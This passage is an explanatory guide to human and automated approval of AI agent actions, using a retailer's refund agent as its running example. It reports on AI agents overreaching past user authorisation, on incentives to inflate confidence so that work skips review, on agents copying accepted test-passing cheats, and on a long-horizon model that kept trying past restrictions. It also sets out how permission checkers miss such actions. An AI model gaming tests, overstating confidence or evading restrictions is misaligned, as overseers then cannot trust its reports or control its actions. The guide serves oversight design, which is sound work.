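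A rule about unusual behaviour can catch patterns that a dollar limit misses, such as ten refunds of $199 in an hour, or one customer's fifth damaged parcel in a month. But someone has to define what is usual, and that definition will be wrong in the week after Christmas, when refunds rise.

Organisations can also forget that refusing is an action. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, has people approve decisions at the shortlisting and final selection stages. A recruiter can easily spot a weak candidate on a shortlist, but will miss a strong one the agent left off unless they can also see the rejected applications. Likewise, a clerk who approves only payments will never see a valid claim that the agent refused. The retailer should also send refusals of large claims to a clerk, and let any customer ask for a person.

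### What a reviewer needs to see

IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and clear, leave out long logs, and include the risk of the action or a confidence score. A yes or no is enough for a simple request, but a reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan before approving it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for the decision.

For a scratched lamp, the clerk might see the $260 price, the delivery date, the customer's photo, the relevant line of the returns policy, and that this is the customer's third damage claim this year. These details should come straight from the order system. If the agent summarizes them instead, a customer who has misled the agent may also mislead the clerk.

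The reviewer also needs to know what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which a programming agent ran exactly the command the user had asked for and did hidden damage. One command deployed a project but also replaced some of its source code with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automated checker allowed both. The paper's system first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of its effects, which in the second case showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The typical report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record. Similarly, refunding one item from a bundle might cancel the discount on the others, and the clerk should see that before approving the refund.

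### Tencent's default permissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent has to make these choices for CodeBuddy, a programming agent that its engineers use. IMDA's case study gives the default settings.

| What the agent wants to do | Default |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
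| Fetch something from the internet | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new tool server first connects |

Users and organisations can change these defaults. A prototype with no real passwords might allow routine edits, while a project connected to live systems should have stricter rules. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. For a database backup command, it explains where the copy will go and that the original will not change.

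The defaults mostly reflect how much harm an action could do, but the length of the approvals does not. An approval to edit files expires with the session, but one to run a shell command can last indefinitely, even though shell commands can edit files and do much more. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring for suspicious commands. If a user has approved a command that fetches a web page, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. For refunds, the retailer should make each approval cover one payment on one order, so that a clerk who approves a $260 refund for a lamp has not also approved the next refund.

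### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because most of what an agent proposes may be fine. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A clerk who reads every request and never makes a mistake will accept 99% of them, while a careless clerk who rejects 70 at random will accept 93%, including about nine of the ten harmful ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approved about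 99% of the requests it received.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. These rejections show that people don't accept everything, but the gap doesn't measure how much attention users pay, because someone may reject a sound plan if they prefer a different approach.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who could lose their own files. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product decision. Even so, the result should worry a retailer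 whose clerks would face 58 requests a day. If a clerk catches 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, reviewing plain returns is worthwhile only where an error would cost more than about $6,100.

Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less checking than one that requires it only for actions that matter.

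### Auditing the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate as one of two measures of whether people are still reviewing properly. This is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean that they are approving proposals without checking them, or that the agent's proposals are good. A high rate can mislead too, because a clerk who keeps rewording the agent's polite replies will have a high rate without stopping any wrong payments.

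The second measure is response time. A clerk who approves a disputed $900 claim in three seconds probably hasn't read it, but three seconds may be enough for a shirt in the wrong size, so the retailer should at least compare times for similar cases. A long response time doesn't prove that the clerk was reading, because the clerk may have been doing something else. Clerks who know that someone is timing them can also wait before they click.

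IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This could identify a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but if most of the team has stopped, the one who differs may be the only one still paying attention.

None of these measures shows how many errors the clerks catch. The retailer could copy Anthropic's experiment by planting known mistakes in the queue and setting the payment software to hold those refunds whatever the clerk decides. Clerks should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. If a clerk catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Pooling results for the whole team would give a more precise estimate sooner.

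Reviewers also need to know what mistakes to look for. X0PA trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual careers, and the retailer could show clerks the errors from its shadow trial. When no reviewer is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default, so a customer who requests a refund overnight would wait until morning.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the usual starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still start with manual approval.

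Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed. These run without a check, but auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run any code. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without a check because developers can review them later in the project's version history. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools, and a language model checks these actions.

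The checker works in two steps. It first gives a quick yes or no without any reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one runs only occasionally.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving a bad action, and leaves out the contents because they may include planted instructions. If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

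Fixed rules still apply on top of the checker. For example, no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders or using a tool that an organisation has marked as always needing approval. The retailer could likewise keep a list of refunds that always go to a clerk, whatever an automated checker would decide.

### How well it works

Anthropic tested the checker on real actions by its employees' agents, real cases in which an agent had overreached, and invented attempts to steal data. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions a check blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through.

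| | False positives (10,000 real actions) | False negatives (52 real overreaching actions) | False negatives (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first had flagged. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for a well-meaning agent, but also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that someone noticed, either because an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The 5.7% is more precise, but it comes from invented attacks.

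In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

However, people may rarely review actions carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. The dangerous commands were intended to be clearly dangerous, and a checker may do much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

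Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with deliberately vague requests. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files from certain experiments but doesn't mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Claude Code's checker let through 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was entitled to. The checkers in Alibaba's Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex let through 80% and 93%. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions, far more than the 0.4% Anthropic found in ordinary use.

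The test's design partly explains these numbers. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human reviewer with the same information might have approved them too. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. But the added rules were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, while a company would have to write its own and would probably forget some.

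The study also found a drawback in hiding what the agent has read from the checker. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that can't look up the owner can't tell whether the job belongs to someone else. In a separate comparison using a common checking procedure, checkers that knew the rules missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without this information and 4% with it. A refund checker could avoid most of the risk of planted instructions by getting the facts it needs from the order system instead of reading the customer's message.

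### Why interruption rates are hard to compare

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has a similar automated reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this mode were interrupted at least once. Anthropic's users also rejected 7% of prompts, given their 93% acceptance rate, but the match is a coincidence. Anthropic measured how often people refused individual prompts, while Cursor measured the share of whole chats in which the software stopped to involve a person.

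A chat can contain many actions, so even a low chance of interrupting the user per action can add up. If that chance were 0.4%, a chat with 18 actions would have about a 7% chance of at least one interruption. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, but it examines only a small share of all actions, and after a block the agent often finds a safer alternative without involving the user.

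Trębacz and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for OpenAI's version, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven, only three of which reached a person. These figures measure how much work the system saves, but a reviewer that approved everything would save even more. To judge safety, a buyer needs to know what share of harmful actions get through. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of synthetic overreaching actions, while Gomes and McPeak give no such figure for Cursor's.

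### What these rates would mean for refunds

Suppose the retailer used a checker with auto mode's error rates on all 50,000 refunds, 50 of them harmful. At a 17% false-negative rate, the checker would miss 8 or 9 harmful refunds, though that rate is uncertain and the number could be anywhere from about 5 to 15. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, it would also block about 200 of the 49,950 harmless refunds. Only about one in six blocked refunds would be harmful, but a clerk could review them all in about eight hours a year.

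The retailer could instead send everything that the first check flags to a clerk. Only about three harmful refunds would get past that check, but the clerks would have to read nearly 4,300 cases instead of about 240. The extra work would cost about $3,400 a year and stop at most five more harmful refunds, or roughly $650 for each. That is worth paying if each error costs $4,000, but not if each costs $20. The estimate assumes that the clerks catch every harmful refund they see, which Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt.

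This is only an illustration, because nobody measured those rates on refunds. Auto mode checks whether an agent is doing something its user didn't authorise. A refund to a customer who lies convincingly would look authorised, so a similar checker might miss most fraud. It might do better on refunds that break a stated rule, and the results from Yang and colleagues suggest giving it the rules in full. "Issue valid refunds" is too vague. The checker could compare a refund with a rule like "Refund only the order under discussion, within 30 days of delivery, after the warehouse has scanned the parcel", although the payment software could enforce most of that rule directly.

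### Letting the agent decide when to ask

The agent could also decide when to involve a clerk. It would attach a confidence figure to each refund, and the software would pay those at 90% or above and send the rest for approval. If the figures were accurate, the clerks would spend their time on the refunds the agent is most likely to get wrong.

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) argue that this arrangement can reward an agent for overstating its confidence. They assume that approval depends on the confidence the agent reports, and that the agent has information about its chance of being right that the retailer lacks. They also assume that the agent is rewarded both for reporting its confidence accurately and for actions that go ahead, and that its true chance of success on some tasks is below the threshold. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive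 anyone, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and here that can be reporting an inflated figure.

To reward accuracy, they use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over many cases, the best strategy under this score alone is to report the true chance of success. Reporting anything else adds an average penalty equal to the square of the gap. Once approval brings a reward of its own, overstating pays whenever:

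**reward for approval > weight on accuracy × (threshold − true chance of success)²**

Suppose the weight on accuracy is 400 points, approval is worth 1 point, and the threshold is 90%.

| True chance of success | Average penalty for reporting 90% | Reward for approval | Most rewarding report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 400 × 0.03² = 0.36 | 1 | 90% |
| 80% | 400 × 0.10² = 4 | 1 | 80%, which is accurate |

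With these numbers, the agent does best by reporting 90% whenever its true chance is between 85% and 90%. The retailer could allow for this by raising the threshold to 95%, because the agent would then gain from inflating its report to 95% only when the true chance was at least 90%. But if approval were worth more than 4 points, even a threshold of 100% would let through some cases with a true chance below 90%. The retailer would also need to know the weights, and a company that buys its model from a supplier usually doesn't know them.

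The trilemma in the title is that if some tasks fall below the threshold, an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking. It can manage any two. A refund agent could decide each case as well as it can, report its doubts, and wait for a clerk on the hard ones. It could make the same decisions but overstate its confidence to avoid waiting. Or it could report accurately and never wait, by choosing a safer but less useful action in hard cases, such as offering a small store credit.

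Lovén and colleagues tested the idea on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 questions. For each question, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one with the highest combined reward. When clearing the threshold earned a large reward, the error in the confidence figures was 41% higher than when clearing it earned nothing. On questions the model usually got wrong, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence just above the threshold, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models gave similar results. The experiment shows that such a reward favours inflated figures. It doesn't show that commercial agents have learned to inflate theirs, because the researchers used the reward to choose among answers, not to train a model.

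The experiment measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because asking the model to state its confidence had failed. In that earlier attempt, the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest, whether or not they were right. A retailer that asked its agent "how sure are you?" might get equally useless answers.

Whether the argument applies to a given refund agent depends on how its developer trained it. Even if nobody rewarded the model for getting past an approval threshold, rewards for finishing tasks could have a similar effect. The retailer could also create the incentive by testing several versions of the agent's instructions and keeping the one that sends the fewest cases to clerks.

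Lovén and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first is to decide in advance which cases the agent must hand over and enforce that rule, so the agent can't gain by overstating its confidence. The second is to have a separate model estimate the chance of success and reward that model only for accuracy. It needs the same information as the agent, and its mistakes near the threshold would let some doubtful refunds through. OpenAI separates the roles for a similar reason. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle.

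The retailer can also compare the agent's confidence with how often it is right. By a formula in the paper, about 600 cases would be enough to reliably detect confidence that is ten percentage points too high, and about 2,400 would be enough for five points. Until it has done this, the retailer can send a refund to a clerk when the agent's confidence is low, but should not skip an approval that the rules require because the agent's confidence is high. An overconfident agent would then send fewer refunds to a clerk than it should, but it couldn't pay anything that the fixed rules don't allow.

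## Deciding when a good record justifies more access

The refund agent's permissions expire after three months. By then it has handled about 7,500 plain returns. Suppose nobody has found a mistake in any of them. The head of customer service now wants to raise the agent's $200 limit and let it settle damage claims too. A good record is a natural reason to give an agent more access, as it is with a new employee. The strength of that reason depends on how many cases the record contains, who checked them, and how closely the new work resembles the old.

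### Schemes in which agents earn access

Several organisations have published rules for this decision. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, gives agents job titles and sets conditions for promotion.

| Level | What the agent may do | Record required to reach this level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None |
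| Junior | Propose actions, which a person must approve | Two weeks as an Intern |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | Four weeks as a Junior, with more than 95% accuracy |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and pass on unusual cases | Eight weeks as a Senior, with more than 99% accuracy |

At every step, the agent also needs a security check, a measurable benefit to the business, no history of critical incidents, and sign-off from the people responsible for it. The scheme lists automated refunds "within limits" as Senior work. The retailer's agent began making payments to customers after a four-week shadow trial, two weeks sooner than the scheme allows.

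*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a more automated design. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from "Probation", where it can only read and list things, to "Autonomous", where it has full access and people audit its work afterwards. Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum for all 50 actions. A serious safety failure moves it down immediately.

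Neither organisation offers much evidence for its numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team that adopted the scheme. People approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without changes, but this doesn't show that 95% was the right threshold. AWS calls its weights and tier boundaries a "starting template" and reports no results from using them. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a framework that the security company Sublime Security uses for its own agents, has five levels and no numerical thresholds. Its advice to buyers is to demand proof from their own environment, and later to compare months of results with those of human analysts. This is sensible, but two managers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

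The published thresholds look weak when applied to refunds. An agent with 95% accuracy would get 1,500 of the year's 30,000 plain returns wrong. At $20 each, the errors would cost $30,000, more than the $25,000 of clerks' time the agent saves. The Cloud Security Alliance also measures a Junior's accuracy partly by how often people accept its recommendations, so a reviewer who accepted them without reading would get the agent promoted sooner. The Alliance requires adversarial testing only before promotion to Principal, although a refund agent reads messages from strangers from its first day.

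AWS's scheme requires a minimum safety score, however well an agent does elsewhere, but no minimum accuracy score. An agent with full marks on everything else could therefore reach the top tier while getting 16 actions in 100 wrong. The scheme relies on operators to notice and reject those actions, which would lower the agent's safety score enough to prevent the promotion.

Other parts of AWS's design don't depend on the choice of threshold. Software outside the agent enforces the tiers. A single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks a new version's release. When one agent passes work to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent on probation can't use a trusted agent's access.

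### What a clean record proves

Some simple statistics can replace the guesswork. Suppose every refund has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and that one refund has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* refunds are all correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, there is only about a 5% chance of 3,000 correct refunds in a row. A retailer that sees 3,000 can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, the idea that the agent's error rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a general rule:

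**upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean actions**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean refunds needed | Time if the agent handled every refund (137 a day) | Time on plain returns alone (82 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 22 days | 37 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 219 days | 366 days |

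The agent's 7,500 clean refunds rule out error rates above about 1 in 2,500. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the retailer would have to wait a year, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

By the same rule, a clean run over AWS's 50-action window rules out only error rates above about 6%. An agent that gets 1 action in 20 wrong needs about 240 actions, on average, to complete its first run of 50 without an error, and the refund agent handles that many in three days. A threshold in weeks means little without a count of the actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's eight weeks without a critical incident would cover about 4,600 plain returns, enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 1,500. For an agent that acts once a day, eight weeks would rule out only rates above about 1 in 19.

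Few records stay clean for long. One error in *n* actions raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. If a clerk found one wrong refund among the 7,500, the bound would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,600. The agent would still be good enough for plain returns, where an error costs $20. Requiring a spotless record would rule out many agents like this one and give the people who run an agent a reason not to look for mistakes.

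### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the limits of testing for software whose failure might kill people. The target for the most critical aircraft systems is around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one machine.

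They also calculated that if an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and watches it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. After 7,500 correct refunds, the retailer should therefore expect about a 50% chance of at least one mistake in the next 7,500. The chance that the next 75,000 will all be correct is about 1 in 11.

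An observer can start with a more favourable view given other evidence, such as sound engineering, experience with similar systems, or a backup built by a separate team. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence raises the level of reliability people can demonstrate, but by far too little to meet the most demanding targets. AI developers face a version of this problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

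An AI agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft to refund a shirt, but it would need to be nearly that reliable before a retailer gave it the full customer database. The danger there is a $1 million theft, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 a year. To rule out a higher chance from the agent's record alone, the retailer would need 3,000 years without a theft. An engineer can instead restrict the agent to one order at a time with a few days' work.

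### Where the calculation goes wrong

The 3/*n* rule gives a best case, because real records seldom meet all of its assumptions.

The refunds are not independent. The 7,500 might include 40 for orders paid partly with a gift card. The agent will probably get all 40 right or all 40 wrong, depending on whether it has understood the gift card rule, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40. If the whole record came in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, it would be worth about 750 independent refunds, and the bound would be 1 in 250.

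Somebody also has to notice the errors. The *n* in the formula counts only the refunds that someone checked, so if clerks audited one in ten, *n* is 750 again. If they notice only half of the errors in the refunds they check, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected, it rises to about 22/*n*. Even with every refund checked, the record would then rule out only error rates above about 1 in 340. Complaints won't reveal many of the missed errors, because customers who receive too much money rarely report it. AWS adds made-up cases, whose right answers are known, to an agent's live work, which catches errors that nobody would report. Those cases have to look real, because a model that recognises them as tests may handle them more carefully than the rest.

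For a good record to justify more access, the system also has to stay the same. A retailer that rewrites the agent's instructions after each mistake is probably improving the agent, but a slightly different system handled the refunds before the latest rewrite. So the current version's record may be much shorter than the full log.

The work can change even if the agent doesn't. A record from March to May includes no returned Christmas presents. It also includes only the cases the clerks were willing to leave to the agent.

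Fraud is the biggest problem for the calculation, which assumes that complaints arrive at random. A fraudster looks for a story that works and then reuses it, perhaps after sharing it with friends. The agent's error rate could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 within a week, even though the agent hasn't changed. With a $200 limit, fraud may not be worth the effort. Raising the limit may attract fraudsters whose absence had kept the record clean.

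### From small tasks to large ones

A good record on short tasks can be a misleading guide to long ones, even when no one is attacking. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete a three-step return correctly 99.7% of the time, but a 60-step dispute with a supplier only about 94% of the time. This assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task. An agent that checks its own work might recover from mistakes and do better.

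Longer tasks can also reveal behaviour that short ones do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it before giving a limited group of staff access, but in use it took unwanted actions that the tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The earlier models had behaved well partly because they gave up early, which a count of their successes would not have shown.

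OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious problems over the next several weeks. It doesn't say how many actions the model took in that time, so an outsider can't calculate a bound. A small group of users, whose access OpenAI could withdraw, found problems that testing had missed, and this is more useful evidence than the weeks without serious problems.

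For the retailer, a damage claim that takes eight messages is a different task from a return that takes one. The agent's record on returns is a reason to try it on damage claims, but none of those returns count toward its record on damage claims.

### From one agent to a group

An agent may also behave differently once it can see what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

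When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' submissions, which an automated check had marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Watching 3,000 of these agents work alone would have been enough to estimate their cheating rate to within about one percentage point. But that estimate would have been about 13 times too low for a team with one accepted cheat in its file, and watching more agents work alone would not have corrected it.

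Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect varied across models. After seeing a single accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The cheat may also give agents a method, since every honest attempt had failed. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the file marked it as rejected. But in one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After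 a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

Some agents cheated without seeing any teammate's work. When agents working alone read a single sentence stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty file. A retailer could easily write something similar, such as "a refund is complete when the payment software accepts it". The payment software checks the amount and the card, but perhaps not the date. An agent with that instruction has some reason to treat a return on day 33 as valid if the software accepts the refund.

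All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the 94% isn't a forecast for customer service. But agents can also start cheating without help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way around the checker while working in a group on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones.

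Vaid's results also suggest that switching to a fresh agent between problems makes an accepted cheat less likely to lead to another. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The refund agent already starts a new session for each case. If the retailer later runs ten copies that share notes on past refunds, it should test the ten together before it relies on the record of one. It should also add a refund to the shared notes only after a clerk has audited it, because several copies may repeat a mistake before anyone finds it.

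### How AI developers widen access

Anthropic now routinely grants Claude access to internal services that it once would have refused. It replaced its models several times during that year, so the change did not follow from one model's long clean record. Anthropic credits better training and safeguards with making failures less likely. Its confidence rests more on how it builds models and the boundaries around them than on any count of past actions. That can be reasonable, just as an airline trusts a new aircraft partly because of the manufacturer's earlier ones. But Anthropic gives no failure rate and doesn't say what evidence it required before it changed its mind, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from getting used to the risk.

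Individual users widen access in a similar way. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. This saves time as long as they notice the problems, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

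OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a more formal process, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. The details below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI does before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Tests the model's conduct and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of staff programming work |
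| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems | Runs more safety tests, reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use, and brings in outside testers for the most capable models |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Not applicable |

The safety reviews between stages cover the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI considers the move from research to staff use a major change in risk, since the model's actions can then affect the company's own systems. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. Once staff use the model for real work, isolation offers less protection, and the company depends more on the model's conduct, automated checks and monitoring. It therefore needs evidence about the model's conduct before isolation is reduced.

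A review of this kind is of little use if every model passes. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is some evidence that the reviews can stop a launch, although OpenAI both sets the bar and judges whether a model meets it.

### Raising one limit at a time

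The head of customer service asked to raise the limit and to add damage claims. The retailer should decide on each request separately, because if it allowed both and wrong payments went up, it would have trouble telling which change caused the increase. It should also keep the $5,000 daily cap, so that the most it can lose in a day stays the same even if the decision is a mistake.

Raising the limit on plain returns from $200 to $400 is the simpler request. Suppose 1,500 plain returns a year fall in that range and a wrong one costs $300. A clerk's review costs 83 cents and catches 80% of errors, so it stops being worthwhile once the agent gets fewer than about 1 in 290 wrong. The three-month record can't show whether the agent is that accurate, because it contains no refund above $200. But the retailer has years of old returns in that range, and it can test the agent on them without issuing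 any refunds.

By the 3/*n* rule, 870 old returns without an error would be enough, but this test is stricter than necessary. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, far better than required, would have only a 42% chance of passing. If the retailer uses 1,830 returns and allows two errors, the same agent has a 72% chance. An agent that gets 1 in 290 wrong has only about a 5% chance of passing either test. The longer test therefore rejects fewer good agents without making it easier for bad ones to pass.

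The evidence also has to be worth collecting. Dropping the reviews would save about $1,250 a year, but having a clerk work through all 1,830 old returns from scratch would take 61 hours and cost about $1,500. Reading only the cases where the agent and the original clerk disagreed, plus a sample of the rest, would be much cheaper.

Before it runs the test, the retailer should write down how many cases it will use, how many errors it will tolerate and who will judge disagreements. A manager who chooses these afterwards, or keeps adding cases until the agent passes, can make almost any result look sufficient.

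| Request | What stays the same | Evidence required beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain returns up to $400 | Original card only; $5,000 a day | 1,830 old returns between $200 and $400, with at most two errors |
| Damage claims up to $50 | As above; a clerk decides any claim the agent would refuse | A new test set, then 300 claims that a clerk also decides independently, with at most five errors |
| Reading a customer's earlier orders, to spot repeated claims | One customer per case | An engineer's failed attempts to get another customer's orders out of the order system |
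| Payments of $4,000 to new accounts | Clerks keep these | About 11,500 clean cases |

Small damage claims need only 300 cases because an error costs about $30, so the retailer can tolerate about 1 error in 29. The request to read earlier orders needs different evidence, because an agent with a perfect record on payments could still reveal one customer's purchases to another. For that request, the retailer should test the software that releases the data. With 50 payments a year of $4,000 each, the retailer would need about 230 years to collect 11,500 cases, and fraudsters could still try something new afterward, so it should stop treating permission for these payments as something the agent could earn.

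After the agent passes the first test, the retailer can raise the limit to $400 and have a clerk check every refund above $200 the next day. The clerk would check about 125 refunds in the first month, which takes about four hours. If those go well, the clerk can check only a sample. Only then should the agent start on damage claims.

### What a model update resets

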